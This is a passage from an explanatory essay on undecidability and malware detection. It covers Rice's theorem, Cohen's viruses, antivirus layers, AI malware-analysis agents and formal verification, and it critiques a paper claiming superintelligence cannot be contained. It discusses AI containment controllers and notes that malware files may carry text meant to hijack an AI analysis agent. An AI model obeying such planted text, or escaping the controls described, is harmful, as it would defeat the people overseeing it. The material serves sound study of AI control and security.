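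Including the file system in the program's input and output solves most of the problem. The input is then the user's typing, the date and the contents of every file, and the output includes the program's changes to those files. It is best to record each change as it happens, because a program may infect a file and then never finish. Cohen's example does this when the year is later than 1984, because its damage is an endless loop. If the output were only the final state of the files, such a run would have no output, even though it had infected a file. With each change recorded, the clean and infected programs compute different functions, and Rice's proof still works because T can run M in memory without changing any file.

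Cohen's phrase "copy of itself" creates one more difficulty, because exact self-copying is not a semantic property. Let V be a virus that writes its own exact text into other files. Let V′ be a program that has an extra, useless line but makes the same changes as V, so it also writes the text of V. The two programs compute the same function, but only V copies itself exactly. If an evolved copy can be any program with the same behaviour, V′ is a virus too, since it writes V, and the property becomes semantic. A defender could also avoid the difficulty by asking whether a program ever changes another program's file, which is a semantic property.

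### Confirming bad behaviour and ruling it out

Rice's theorem does not distinguish between a property that no search can ever confirm and one that a search can confirm whenever it is present. The later Rice–Shapiro theorem does, by showing that if a semantic property is semi-decidable, a function has it exactly when some finite part of the function does. A finite part agrees with the function on finitely many inputs and is undefined everywhere else.

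Infection is semi-decidable because a detector can confirm any infection by running the program in stages. At stage n, it runs the program for n steps on each of the first n inputs. If the program infects a file on the 40th input after 3,000 steps, the detector will find the infection at stage 3,000. A detector that finished one input before starting the next would get stuck on the first input for which the program runs forever.

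The property "never infects anything" is different because no algorithm can confirm it for every program that has it. A program that runs forever without changing any file has this property, and it computes the empty function, which has no values. The empty function is a finite part of every function, including those that viruses compute. If such an algorithm existed, the Rice–Shapiro theorem would therefore imply that viruses never infect anything, which is false.

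The theorem itself follows from two more reductions. Suppose that some function f has a semi-decidable property but none of its finite parts does. Given M and w, write this program:

```
T(x):
1. run M on w for x steps
2. if M has halted by then, run forever
3. otherwise, return f(x)
```

If M never halts, T computes f and has the property. If M halts after n steps, T can return values only for x below n, so it computes a finite part of f and lacks the property. An algorithm that confirms the property whenever a program has it could therefore be run on T to confirm that M never halts. Running M at the same time would show when it does halt, so the two procedures together would decide the halting problem.

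The other reduction rules out a case where f has the property but a function g that extends f does not. T(x) tries to compute f(x) while also running M on w. If M halts, T also starts computing g(x), and it returns whichever value it finds first. T computes g if M halts and f otherwise, so confirming that T's function has the property would again confirm that M never halts.

For some properties, such as halting on every input, no algorithm can confirm every "yes" or every "no". No finite part of a function has a value for every input, so an algorithm can't confirm every "yes". It can't confirm every "no" either, because the empty function, which has no values, is a "no" but is also a finite part of functions for which the answer is "yes". A guarantee that a program will always respond is therefore harder to check than a guarantee that it will never infect a file, because a single bad run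 can at least refute the second guarantee.

Knowing that a program always finishes doesn't help. Suppose a program takes a number x as input, runs M on w for x steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program finishes on every input, and it always returns 0 exactly when M never halts on w. So no algorithm can decide whether all of a program's outputs are acceptable, even for programs known to finish. This argument requires infinitely many inputs. For finite circuits, which have a fixed number of inputs, analogues of Rice's theorem concern how long a check takes.

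### A constructive proof

The proof of Rice's theorem above treats two cases separately, depending on whether the function with no values is in C. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, avoids having to know which case applies. Brossard's proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find an algorithm that determines whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that there is no such algorithm.

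Let e₀ be a program that lacks the property and e₁ a program that has it. For each polynomial D, Brossard builds two programs, S₀ and S₁. Both try every combination of whole numbers in order until one makes D equal to zero. If they find a solution, S₀ then behaves like e₀, and S₁ like e₁. If there is no solution, both run forever. For example, x² − y² − z² − 1 is zero when x is 1 and y and z are 0, so for this polynomial the two programs soon behave differently.

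Suppose a decider for the property exists and we run it on both programs. If D has a solution, the decider must output "no" for S₀ and "yes" for S₁. If D has no solution, the two programs compute the same function, so the decider must output the same answer for both. Comparing the two outputs would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

This proof is constructive, meaning that it never assumes a statement is either true or false without a method for finding out which. Brossard checked it in Rocq (formerly Coq), the software used for the fifth Busy Beaver value, and derived the undecidability of the halting problem from it. Brossard cites an earlier machine-checked proof of Rice's theorem, written in Coq by Forster, Kirst and Smolka in 2019, which used non-constructive steps. The new proof rules out the same deciders as Rice's, and it still depends indirectly on the halting problem, because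 the result about polynomials that it relies on encodes the halting of programs as equations.

### From infection to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same kind of reduction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human, as a program R. R receives an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Their "harming problem" is to decide, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans.

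To prove that this is undecidable, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people in finite time. Running T on I cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so anyone who could solve the harming problem could solve the halting problem. Evans's proof for viruses has the same structure, with a file infection in place of HarmHumans.

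For containment, Alfonseca and colleagues define a controller that must block R from running on D if doing so would harm humans, and must allow it otherwise. A controller that always did this would solve the harming problem, so no such controller exists. To connect this with superintelligence, they assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, that the world can supply any input such a machine could run on, and that R's language includes an operation that harms humans.

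The theorem does not establish that harm will get through, although the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* suggests it. A controller that blocks every run prevents all harm that R could do by running, but it also makes R useless. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this drawback when they consider isolating an AI system completely. A controller could instead allow only the runs that it can show to be harmless. The theorem implies that this controller would sometimes block a harmless run, but not that it would ever allow a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case the error rate is arbitrarily small but not zero, which is compatible with all of the errors being false alarms.

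They also cite Rice's theorem as showing that "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give displaying superintelligence as an example. This is too broad, because the theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend only on the function the machine computes. Having more than 100 states is a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by counting. Superintelligence might not be semantic either if it requires speed, because a program that takes a million years to produce brilliant plans computes the same function as one that produces the same plans in a minute.

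Harm raises the same issue as infection, because the same output may hurt people in one situation and help them in another. To make harm a semantic property, a model has to include the situation in the input and the effects on people in the output. HaltHarm avoids the issue by assuming a routine that always harms. This is enough for the proof, but it doesn't show a real inspector how to recognise harm.

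### Choosing a program that has a proof

The standard reply to such results is that although no method can check every design, a designer can choose one that comes with a proof that it has the desired property. For example, it is easy to prove that a program consisting only of "return x × x" squares its input, even though no algorithm can recognise every squaring program.

HaltHarm shows why choosing a single program may not be enough. It is one fixed program that receives the machine T as part of its input, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether harm will follow. But a designer can instead ask whether any input could make the program cause harm. For HaltHarm, some inputs would, because some Turing machines halt, so a sensible designer would reject it. If the designer deletes the call to HarmHumans, the program can still run any Turing machine, and nobody can predict in general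 whether it will halt, but it no longer harms anyone. Similarly, the owner of a programmable calculator can give it calculations that are very hard to predict, but a proof that it is safe might only need to show that the results go nowhere except the screen.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as intended, and rejected it for superintelligence. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, and would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

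The point about languages is weak, because what matters is the particular program. "Return x × x" is as easy to verify in a Turing-complete language as in a restricted one. Size is also a poor guide, since no one has proved whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, while a program with thousands of simple instructions in a row plainly does. This undercuts Alfonseca and colleagues' other argument, that a superintelligence would be vastly more complex than machines with fewer than five states, the only ones whose Busy Beaver values mathematicians knew at the time.

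Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger point about the world. A proof that R never harms anyone must cover every situation R might encounter, and it needs a model of the world that correctly describes which outputs cause harm. They acknowledge that people safely run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees. They doubt that people could justifiably have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle this.

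A designer who can state the property precisely can run only programs that come with a proof that they have it. A computer can check a finished proof in finite time, even though no algorithm can find a proof, or show that there is none, for every program. Many programming languages do something similar on a small scale. Their compilers reject any program that breaks certain rules about types, such as a rule against adding a number to a piece of text. The rules are syntactic, so the compiler can always check them, but following them guarantees that certain errors will not happen when the program runs. The compiler also rejects some programs that would have worked, and programmers have to rewrite them.

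A correct proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement. Karazoupis demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used such a subtraction in place of an exact equation, which made the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checking programs accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of the statement as coded. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for all but one. The mistake is easy to expose because everyone agrees on what it means for two numbers to add up to 20, whereas we have no comparably precise definition of harming humans.

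The reply also assumes that designers can write a program with its proof in mind. Engineers who train a neural network choose its structure, its training data and what its outputs can control, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input. Training does not normally produce a proof of anything about those weights.

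## How do defenders detect malware anyway?

Most programs that people install come without a proof that they are safe, but someone still has to decide whether to run them. Cohen's theorem rules out a detector that works on every program, always gives an answer, catches every virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector can have any three of these properties, and every method defenders use gives up at least one.

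### Flagging rare events

Cohen was willing to accept both false alarms and misses, and he proposed a definition of suspicious activity that a computer could easily check. An event that is rare in normal use is informative when it happens, so the defender counts such events and raises an alert when the count passes a threshold. Cohen suggested keeping a list, for each file, of every user who had affected it. A user whose name turned up in many other people's files, or spread through them unusually fast, would be a suspect.

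Suppose the threshold is ten changed program files an hour. A virus that infects a hundred files in an hour sets off the alert, but so does a software updater that replaces fifty, and a virus that infects one file an hour goes unnoticed. Cohen recognised that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. He thought an adaptive threshold would be harder for the attacker to work out, and that the defender could set the threshold low enough to slow an undetected virus without disrupting normal work. The systems he examined couldn't have supported even this kind of monitoring, because none recorded who owned a program that another user ran.

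### Recognising known malware

The simplest layer of a commercial scanner misses new malware but raises very few false alarms. It computes a hash of each file, a short string of digits that depends on every byte, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so this layer rarely flags a harmless file unless someone added its hash to the list by mistake. But a copy of known malware with one byte changed has a different hash, so this layer misses it.

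A signature is looser than a hash. An analyst who has several variants of a virus looks for a sequence of bytes that they share and harmless programs lack, and the scanner searches every file for it. Cohen's program that refuses to run any file starting with 1234567 is a scanner with one signature. A shorter signature matches more variants, but also more harmless files. Hashes and signatures are properties of a file's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them and the scanner always finishes. But the scanner catches only malware that an analyst has already seen, or close relatives of it.

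Vendors shorten the wait for new signatures by keeping some of them on their own servers. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) notes that this lets vendors classify suspicious files in real time and keeps malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. Keeping signatures on servers also makes Cohen's contradictory virus even less of a practical worry, because that virus has to run the detector on its own code.

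### Judging an unfamiliar file

For files that match nothing on the lists, scanners use heuristics, which are rules of thumb. A static heuristic gives a file points for features that are common in malware, such as compressed code or a request to read another program's memory, and flags it if the total is high enough. This applies Cohen's threshold to features of the text instead of events. The heuristic can catch new malware, but it also flags some harmless programs, because installers contain compressed code and debugging tools read other programs' memory.

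An emulator runs the file inside a simulated computer and records what the file does. If the file unpacks hidden code, the scanner can search that code for signatures too. People won't wait long for a file to open, so the emulator has to stop after a fixed number of steps or a few seconds. Like the 1,000-step detector described earlier, it misses anything the program would do after that.

A behaviour monitor lets the program run on the real computer and stops it if its actions form a suspicious pattern, such as rewriting hundreds of documents within a minute. The monitor can keep watching for as long as the program runs. But a pattern takes time to appear, so some documents may be lost before the monitor reacts. Some products therefore also reverse the changes a program made before it was stopped.

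In March 2026, AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, measured how these layers work together in 20 consumer products, using 10,000 samples of recent and widespread Windows malware. Each product scanned the samples offline and then online. The laboratory then ran every sample that the scans had missed, and counted a miss if the product didn't prevent or reverse all the changes the sample made within a set time. It also scanned and ran clean files. The results for five of the products show how much they differ.

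| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Protected after running the rest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, the online scans missed 3.2% of the samples, but the products stopped more than 90% of the missed samples when those ran. About one sample in 500 still compromised the computer.

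Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. One detector can still do better than another on both. Kaspersky's product let only three samples through and raised two false alarms, while Panda's did much worse on both counts. AV-Comparatives considers both errors when it gives awards. F-Secure blocked four more samples than Bitdefender but raised 19 false alarms to Bitdefender's four, and received the lower award.

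These percentages describe malware that someone had already found. The laboratory chose widespread samples, which vendors are more likely to have seen, though it also made the test harder by removing some older samples that every product detected. The false alarms are counts, not rates, because the test report doesn't give the number of clean files. Half of the 20 products use an engine from Avast, Bitdefender or Avira. Avast, AVG and Norton share an engine and had identical results in every column. Because different brands can share an engine, Cohen's advice that users should run different defences is harder to follow than it looks.

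### Learned classifiers and rare malware

A learned classifier also gives each file a score, but engineers fit its scoring rules to examples instead of writing them by hand. Software first turns each file into a list of numbers, called features, such as its size, how often each byte value occurs and which system functions it calls. Training then adjusts the classifier until malicious examples tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. The detector flags a file as malware if its score is above a set threshold.

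*EMBER2024* (2025) is a public benchmark for such classifiers. It provides features and labels for more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats, along with 14 trained classifiers. It also includes a challenge set of evasive malware, believed to be the first of its kind. A classifier's average score on ordinary files doesn't show how well it does when someone is trying to fool it. The paper also examines evasive malware and newly emerging families, and calls for more work on robust classifiers.

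Even an accurate classifier can produce many false alerts if malware is rare among the files it scans. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier flags 99% of the malicious files and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 malicious files, it flags 990.
- Of the 999,000 harmless files, it flags 999.

The company gets 1,989 alerts, and about half of them are wrong. In general, if a fraction p of the files are malicious, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

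share of alerts that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Improving the detection rate to 100% would barely help here, because 999 of the 1,999 alerts would still be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 wrong alerts, so more than 90% would be right. A vendor whose product scans many clean files therefore has good reason to accept a few more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

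The company could instead run the 1,989 flagged files through a second detector. About half of these files are malicious, which makes the second detector's task much easier. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 980 of the malicious files and only one harmless file. But two detectors usually make some of the same mistakes, because an unusual harmless file often triggers both. The second check is most useful when it works differently from the first, and for a long time that meant using a human expert.

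### AI agents that take files apart

When experts can't classify a file from the outside, they reverse-engineer it, working out what the program does from its machine code. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype AI agent for this work.

The agent starts with automated tools that identify the file's type and structure. It then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of which parts of the code can lead to which others. A language model works through the important functions one at a time, calling decompilers (programs that turn machine code back into something like source code) and other tools as needed. It logs each finding so that a person can later see how it reached its verdict. Another tool checks the claims in the draft report against the log, using statements from Microsoft's experts. In one case, this tool flagged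 a claim about anti-debugging code as unsupported. The agent still classified the file correctly, because other code in the file shut down antivirus programs.

Microsoft reports the agent's precision, which is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and its recall, which is the share of malicious files that it flags. On a public collection of Windows drivers, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83, and the agent flagged 2% of the harmless drivers. A second test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify. On these, precision was 0.89 and the agent flagged 4% of the harmless files, but recall was only 0.26, meaning that it missed about three-quarters of the malware.

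The precision of 0.89 also depends on where the files came from. By the formula above, these figures imply that more than half of the hard files were malicious. If an agent with the same error rates scanned the company's million files, it would raise 260 correct alerts and about 40,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. The agent is far more useful for rechecking files that other systems have already set aside.

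AI systems have improved at reverse engineering since then. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a benchmark of compiled programs, where GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor belonging to the hacking group Turla. None of these results measures how often an agent's verdicts about malware are right.

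Whether a program counts as malware can depend on what the computer's owner wants, so understanding what the program does may not be enough to classify it. A related problem is that malware classification has no "computable validator", as Microsoft puts it. A computer can check a proof written by an AI system, but only expert review can confirm that a file is malicious. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) therefore lets an agent plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but leaves verifying the findings to a human analyst. Zeltser also advises running the agent in an isolated laboratory, because the file may contain text meant to hijack it. Language models, like Cohen's computers, do not sharply separate data from instructions.

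When neither the agent nor the expert can tell whether a file is malicious, they can leave it unclassified. Some files then get no verdict, but this avoids both false positives and false negatives. Someone still has to decide whether the file may run in the meantime, and a cautious organisation will block it.

### Restricting what may run

A company can apply that answer to everything it hasn't approved. An allow-list contains the hashes of approved programs, and the computer refuses to run any others. Checking a file against a finite list is trivially decidable, and a new virus is not on the list. But the computer also refuses every harmless program that nobody has approved, including new versions of approved ones. An allow-list therefore suits a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years, much better than it suits a programmer, who creates new programs all day.

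Code signing saves the company from having to list every file. The developer computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key, and the user's computer checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the program since, the check fails. Cohen had suggested a similar scheme without cryptography, in which the system would record which users had affected each piece of information. A rule could require user B to certify a program before C could pass it on to A. A valid signature shows who vouched for the program but not that the program is harmless, so its value depends on how carefully the signer checked the program and how well the signer guards the key.

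Allow-lists also have trouble with programs that run other programs. Cohen pointed out that an interpreter, such as one for Basic, can run infected programs even if the interpreter itself never changes. An administrator who approves an interpreter must therefore also control which scripts it may run, or limit what those scripts can do.

A sandbox sets such limits by giving a program access to only some of the computer's files and services and blocking every attempt to go beyond them. If it never lets a program write to another program's file, no program inside it can infect anything, not even the contradictory virus. Like the monitor that blocks exact self-copies, the sandbox only has to detect a forbidden step when the program attempts it.

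The same approach works for any rule that a program breaks at a definite step. It doesn't work for a requirement such as "eventually finishes", because there is no particular step at which a program breaks it. A sandbox can at best set a deadline and stop any program that exceeds it, which will sometimes stop a program that was about to finish.

A strict sandbox stops many useful programs from working. Cohen's extreme example was a system that can only display files. Nothing can infect it, and he thought it might be practical for a fixed database or a mail system, but certainly not for software development. A compiler has to write program files, and a backup tool has to read everything. Any malicious code inside a program can use the permissions that the user grants to make the program work.

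Cohen noticed that cautious rules can also get stricter over time. One of his schemes gives each piece of information a distance, the number of times users have shared it, and makes information unusable above some limit. The output of a process gets the largest distance among its inputs, whether or not that input affected it. If a user shares a file with distance 8 with someone whose process has distance 2, sharing raises the file's distance to 9. Once the process reads the file, it also has distance 9, and so does everything it produces afterwards. Tracing exactly which inputs affected an output is NP-complete, so no efficient method for it is known. A system that uses cautious estimates instead of exact tracing makes more and more information unusable, and Cohen concluded that such systems tend towards complete isolation.

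### Checking a program before it runs

Blocking a program while it runs is sometimes too late or too slow. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a feature called eBPF that lets administrators load small programs into it, for instance to filter network traffic. eBPF is useful because these programs run at full speed inside the kernel, but a mistake there could crash the whole machine. Linux therefore has a verifier that checks each program before it runs and rejects any program it can't establish will be safe on every run.

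The verifier follows each possible path through the program. The inputs aren't available yet, so it tracks the range each value must lie in rather than the exact value. When the program reads an entry from a table, the whole range of possible positions must fall inside the table. The verifier accepts an ordinary loop only if it can follow the loop to its end, and it rejects a program if it has to process more than a million instructions to check it. The Goldbach search would fail this check whether the conjecture is true or false.

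Some safe programs fail too. Suppose that a table has only two entries, numbered 0 and 1, and that x is any whole number.

```
1. i = remainder of x × x divided by 4
2. read entry i of the table
```

The square of an even number leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, and the square of an odd number leaves 1, so this program never reads outside the table. But the verifier tracks only ranges, not facts about squares. It calculates that a remainder after division by 4 lies between 0 and 3, and rejects the program because 2 and 3 are outside the table. The programmer can fix this by adding a line that stops the program if i is greater than 1. The verifier then accepts the program, even though the added line never has any effect.

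Conservative static analysis, the general technique behind such checkers, examines a program's code without running it and errs only by overestimating what the program could do. Where two paths through a program meet, the analysis merges its findings about each. If a value lies between 0 and 3 on one path and between 10 and 12 on the other, the merged range is 0 to 12, even though the value can never be 5. Many analysers handle loops by widening the ranges until another pass through the loop no longer changes them, which ensures that the analysis finishes. The result covers everything the program could do, and usually some things it couldn't. If none of these behaviours is harmful, the program is safe, but if one is, the analyser can't tell whether the program could actually do it.

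In the terms used earlier, such an analyser is sound but incomplete. Unlike the restrictions in Cohen's distance scheme, its needless rejections don't accumulate, because the programmer can rewrite a rejected program and submit it again. The guarantee depends on the analyser being correct. Linux developers have repeatedly fixed errors in the eBPF verifier that let unsafe programs through.

### Proofs supplied with the code

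A checker could accept more programs if the programmer told it why they are safe. In the example above, the missing fact is a short piece of arithmetic about squares. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea into proof-carrying code.

1. The user publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The developer writes the program, together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
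3. The user's computer works out from the program itself which statement the proof has to establish, and checks each step of the proof.
4. If every step is valid, the program may run. Otherwise the computer rejects it.

The user doesn't have to trust the developer. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the proof still holds for the changed program, which is therefore safe. The developer does the hard part, which is finding the proof. The method's drawback is that it rejects safe programs that have no proof attached.

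For decades the obstacle was that writing proofs took more work than most software projects could manage. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a verified compiler, and about 20 person-years for seL4, a small operating system kernel whose proof has some 200,000 lines.

AI systems have greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal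 statements that cover every input up to a certain size, rather than only the inputs a test tries. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them.

The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could make a program write past the end of a memory buffer.

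This does not mean that Claude did the equivalent of hundreds of seL4 projects. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs establish only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and not every way of using them.
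- They apply to inputs smaller than 64 MB.
- Each program is a single-threaded one, compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory.
- The behaviour of the processor and of Linux comes from a mathematical model, which has to match the real ones.
- The proved property is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

Within these limits, the guarantee is much stronger than testing could provide. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer will ever try more than a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic also published the statements for some programs that Claude could not prove safe. Whether those programs are safe remains an open question, as it does when an analyser outputs "unknown".

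Other groups have loosened some of the restrictions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. Zellic and V12, like Anthropic, worked on compiled code, so nobody has to assume the compiler is free of bugs.

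Crashes are also only one kind of failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the unwritten rules of how a program should work, and notes that these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that lets the wrong person log in may never crash. Cohen's simple virus could also infect a file, run its host and exit normally, so a proof that it never crashes would be correct.

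Proving stronger properties requires a stronger specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone steals a key later. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines that Lean can't justify, which state what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and people have to read those 26,000 lines and decide whether they are right.

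Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck. For malware, the difficulty of writing one depends greatly on the property. "Never writes to another program's file" is easy to state, and a developer could supply a proof of it with most ordinary programs, though not with a compiler or an updater. "Does nothing that its owner would object to" is closer to what people want a malware detector to check, but nobody knows how to state it formally.

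## What changes when programs are finite?

No detector can always decide whether a program with unlimited memory has a certain property, even one as easy to state as "never writes to another program's file". Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, so in principle every question about what a program does on a given computer is decidable, but the method for deciding it can take longer than anyone could wait.

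### Counting states

A computer's state is everything that determines what it does next, including the contents of its memory, disk and processor. If the state fits in n bits, the computer has 2ⁿ possible states. A checker can then decide whether a program on it ever halts, provided that the computer is deterministic, so that each state has exactly one successor, and receives no outside input.

1. Simulate the computer for 2ⁿ steps. If it halts, the answer is "halts".
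2. If it hasn't halted, it has passed through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in. Only 2ⁿ different states exist, so at least one has occurred twice.
3. The same state always leads to the same next state, so the computer will repeat the steps between the two occurrences forever. The answer is "never halts".

The checker needs n bits for the simulated computer and about n more for a counter, so it uses roughly twice as much memory as the computer it checks. It can also decide whether the program ever infects a file, because any action the program ever takes occurs at least once in the first 2ⁿ steps.

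With 20 bits of memory, the simulation takes at most 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. With 300 bits, barely enough for a short sentence, the limit is 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion steps a second, that would take 2 × 10⁸¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. For a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the limit has about 21 billion digits.

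The checker can sometimes finish sooner by simulating two copies of the computer, one twice as fast as the other, and stopping when both are in the same state. This happens soon after the computer enters a loop. The method, usually credited to Robert Floyd, also needs about 2n bits. It is quick for a program that soon starts repeating itself, but slow for one that counts through every number its memory can hold.

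A memory limit also changes what the checker has to decide. On a real computer, the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would run out of memory once its numbers became too large to store. Whether it infects a file would then depend only on the even numbers that fit in memory, so the checker could answer correctly without settling the conjecture.

Outside input makes checking harder, because a computer that is repeating itself may leave the loop when a message arrives. Each state can have several successors, so the checker must determine whether any sequence of inputs leads to an infection. It can mark the starting state, then keep marking every state that could follow a marked one until there are no new states to mark. This always finishes, but a table of marks takes 2ⁿ bits.

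In 1970 Walter Savitch found a method that needs only about n² bits of memory, though it takes even more time. To check whether state A leads to state B within 2ᵏ steps, it tries every possible halfway state M and checks whether A leads to M and M leads to B, each within half as many steps. It checks each half in the same way, and reuses the first half's memory for the second.

### The contradictory virus needs room for its detector

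The state-counting checker is always right about the programs it covers, so a version of Cohen's contradictory virus built to defeat it can't be one of them. The virus has to run the checker, which makes it too large. Suppose that the checker covers every program that fits, together with its working memory, in 1,000 bits. The checker itself needs about 2,000 bits, and a virus that runs it needs more than that. Someone could build a larger checker that covers this virus, and then a still larger virus to contradict the new checker, but no virus can contradict a checker that is too large for it to run.

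By the same reasoning, a perfect detector for programs of a limited size must be about as large as the programs themselves, or larger. If a checker for all 1,000-bit programs used only 900 bits, a contradictory virus could probably fit the checker and the few extra lines it needs into 1,000 bits. The checker would then be wrong about that virus.

Cohen's argument also limits how fast a detector can be. Suppose a detector D determines whether a program infects a file within its first million steps, and D always finishes within 900,000 steps. The contradictory virus runs D on its own code and infects a file if D outputs "no". That infection happens shortly after step 900,000, before the millionth step, so D is wrong. A detector that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take nearly a million steps. The 1,000-step detector described earlier failed because it used simulation,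 but this argument applies to every method. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965.

A detector could run faster by storing a table with an answer for every program up to some length. A virus that contained the table would be longer than any program listed in it, so there would be no contradiction. But the table would be enormous, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

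The time limit applies only to detectors that must handle every program. A program that counts to a trillion and then infects a file takes a trillion steps, but anyone who reads the code can see what it will do. The theorem partly answers the question Thimbleby and colleagues raised about viruses and detectors with limited resources. Perfect detection becomes possible, but in the worst case it is about as slow as running the program, even when there is only one run to predict.

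### How hardness grows with size

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size n of the instance. If a method takes n³ steps, doubling n multiplies the number of steps by eight. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the number of steps. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time is bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the decision problems that have such a method.

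NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given a solution. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers can be checked in the same way. PSPACE and EXPSPACE limit memory instead of time.

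A Boolean circuit, which combines bits using AND, OR and NOT gates, provides simple examples of the first three classes.

| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Does this circuit output 1 on this input? |
| NP | "Yes" answers checkable in polynomial time | Does this circuit output 1 on any input? |
| coNP | "No" answers checkable in polynomial time | Does this circuit output 0 on every input? |
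| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long it takes | Does this program halt on a computer with n bits of memory, if n counts towards the size of the instance? |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory | The same, if only the digits of n count towards the size |

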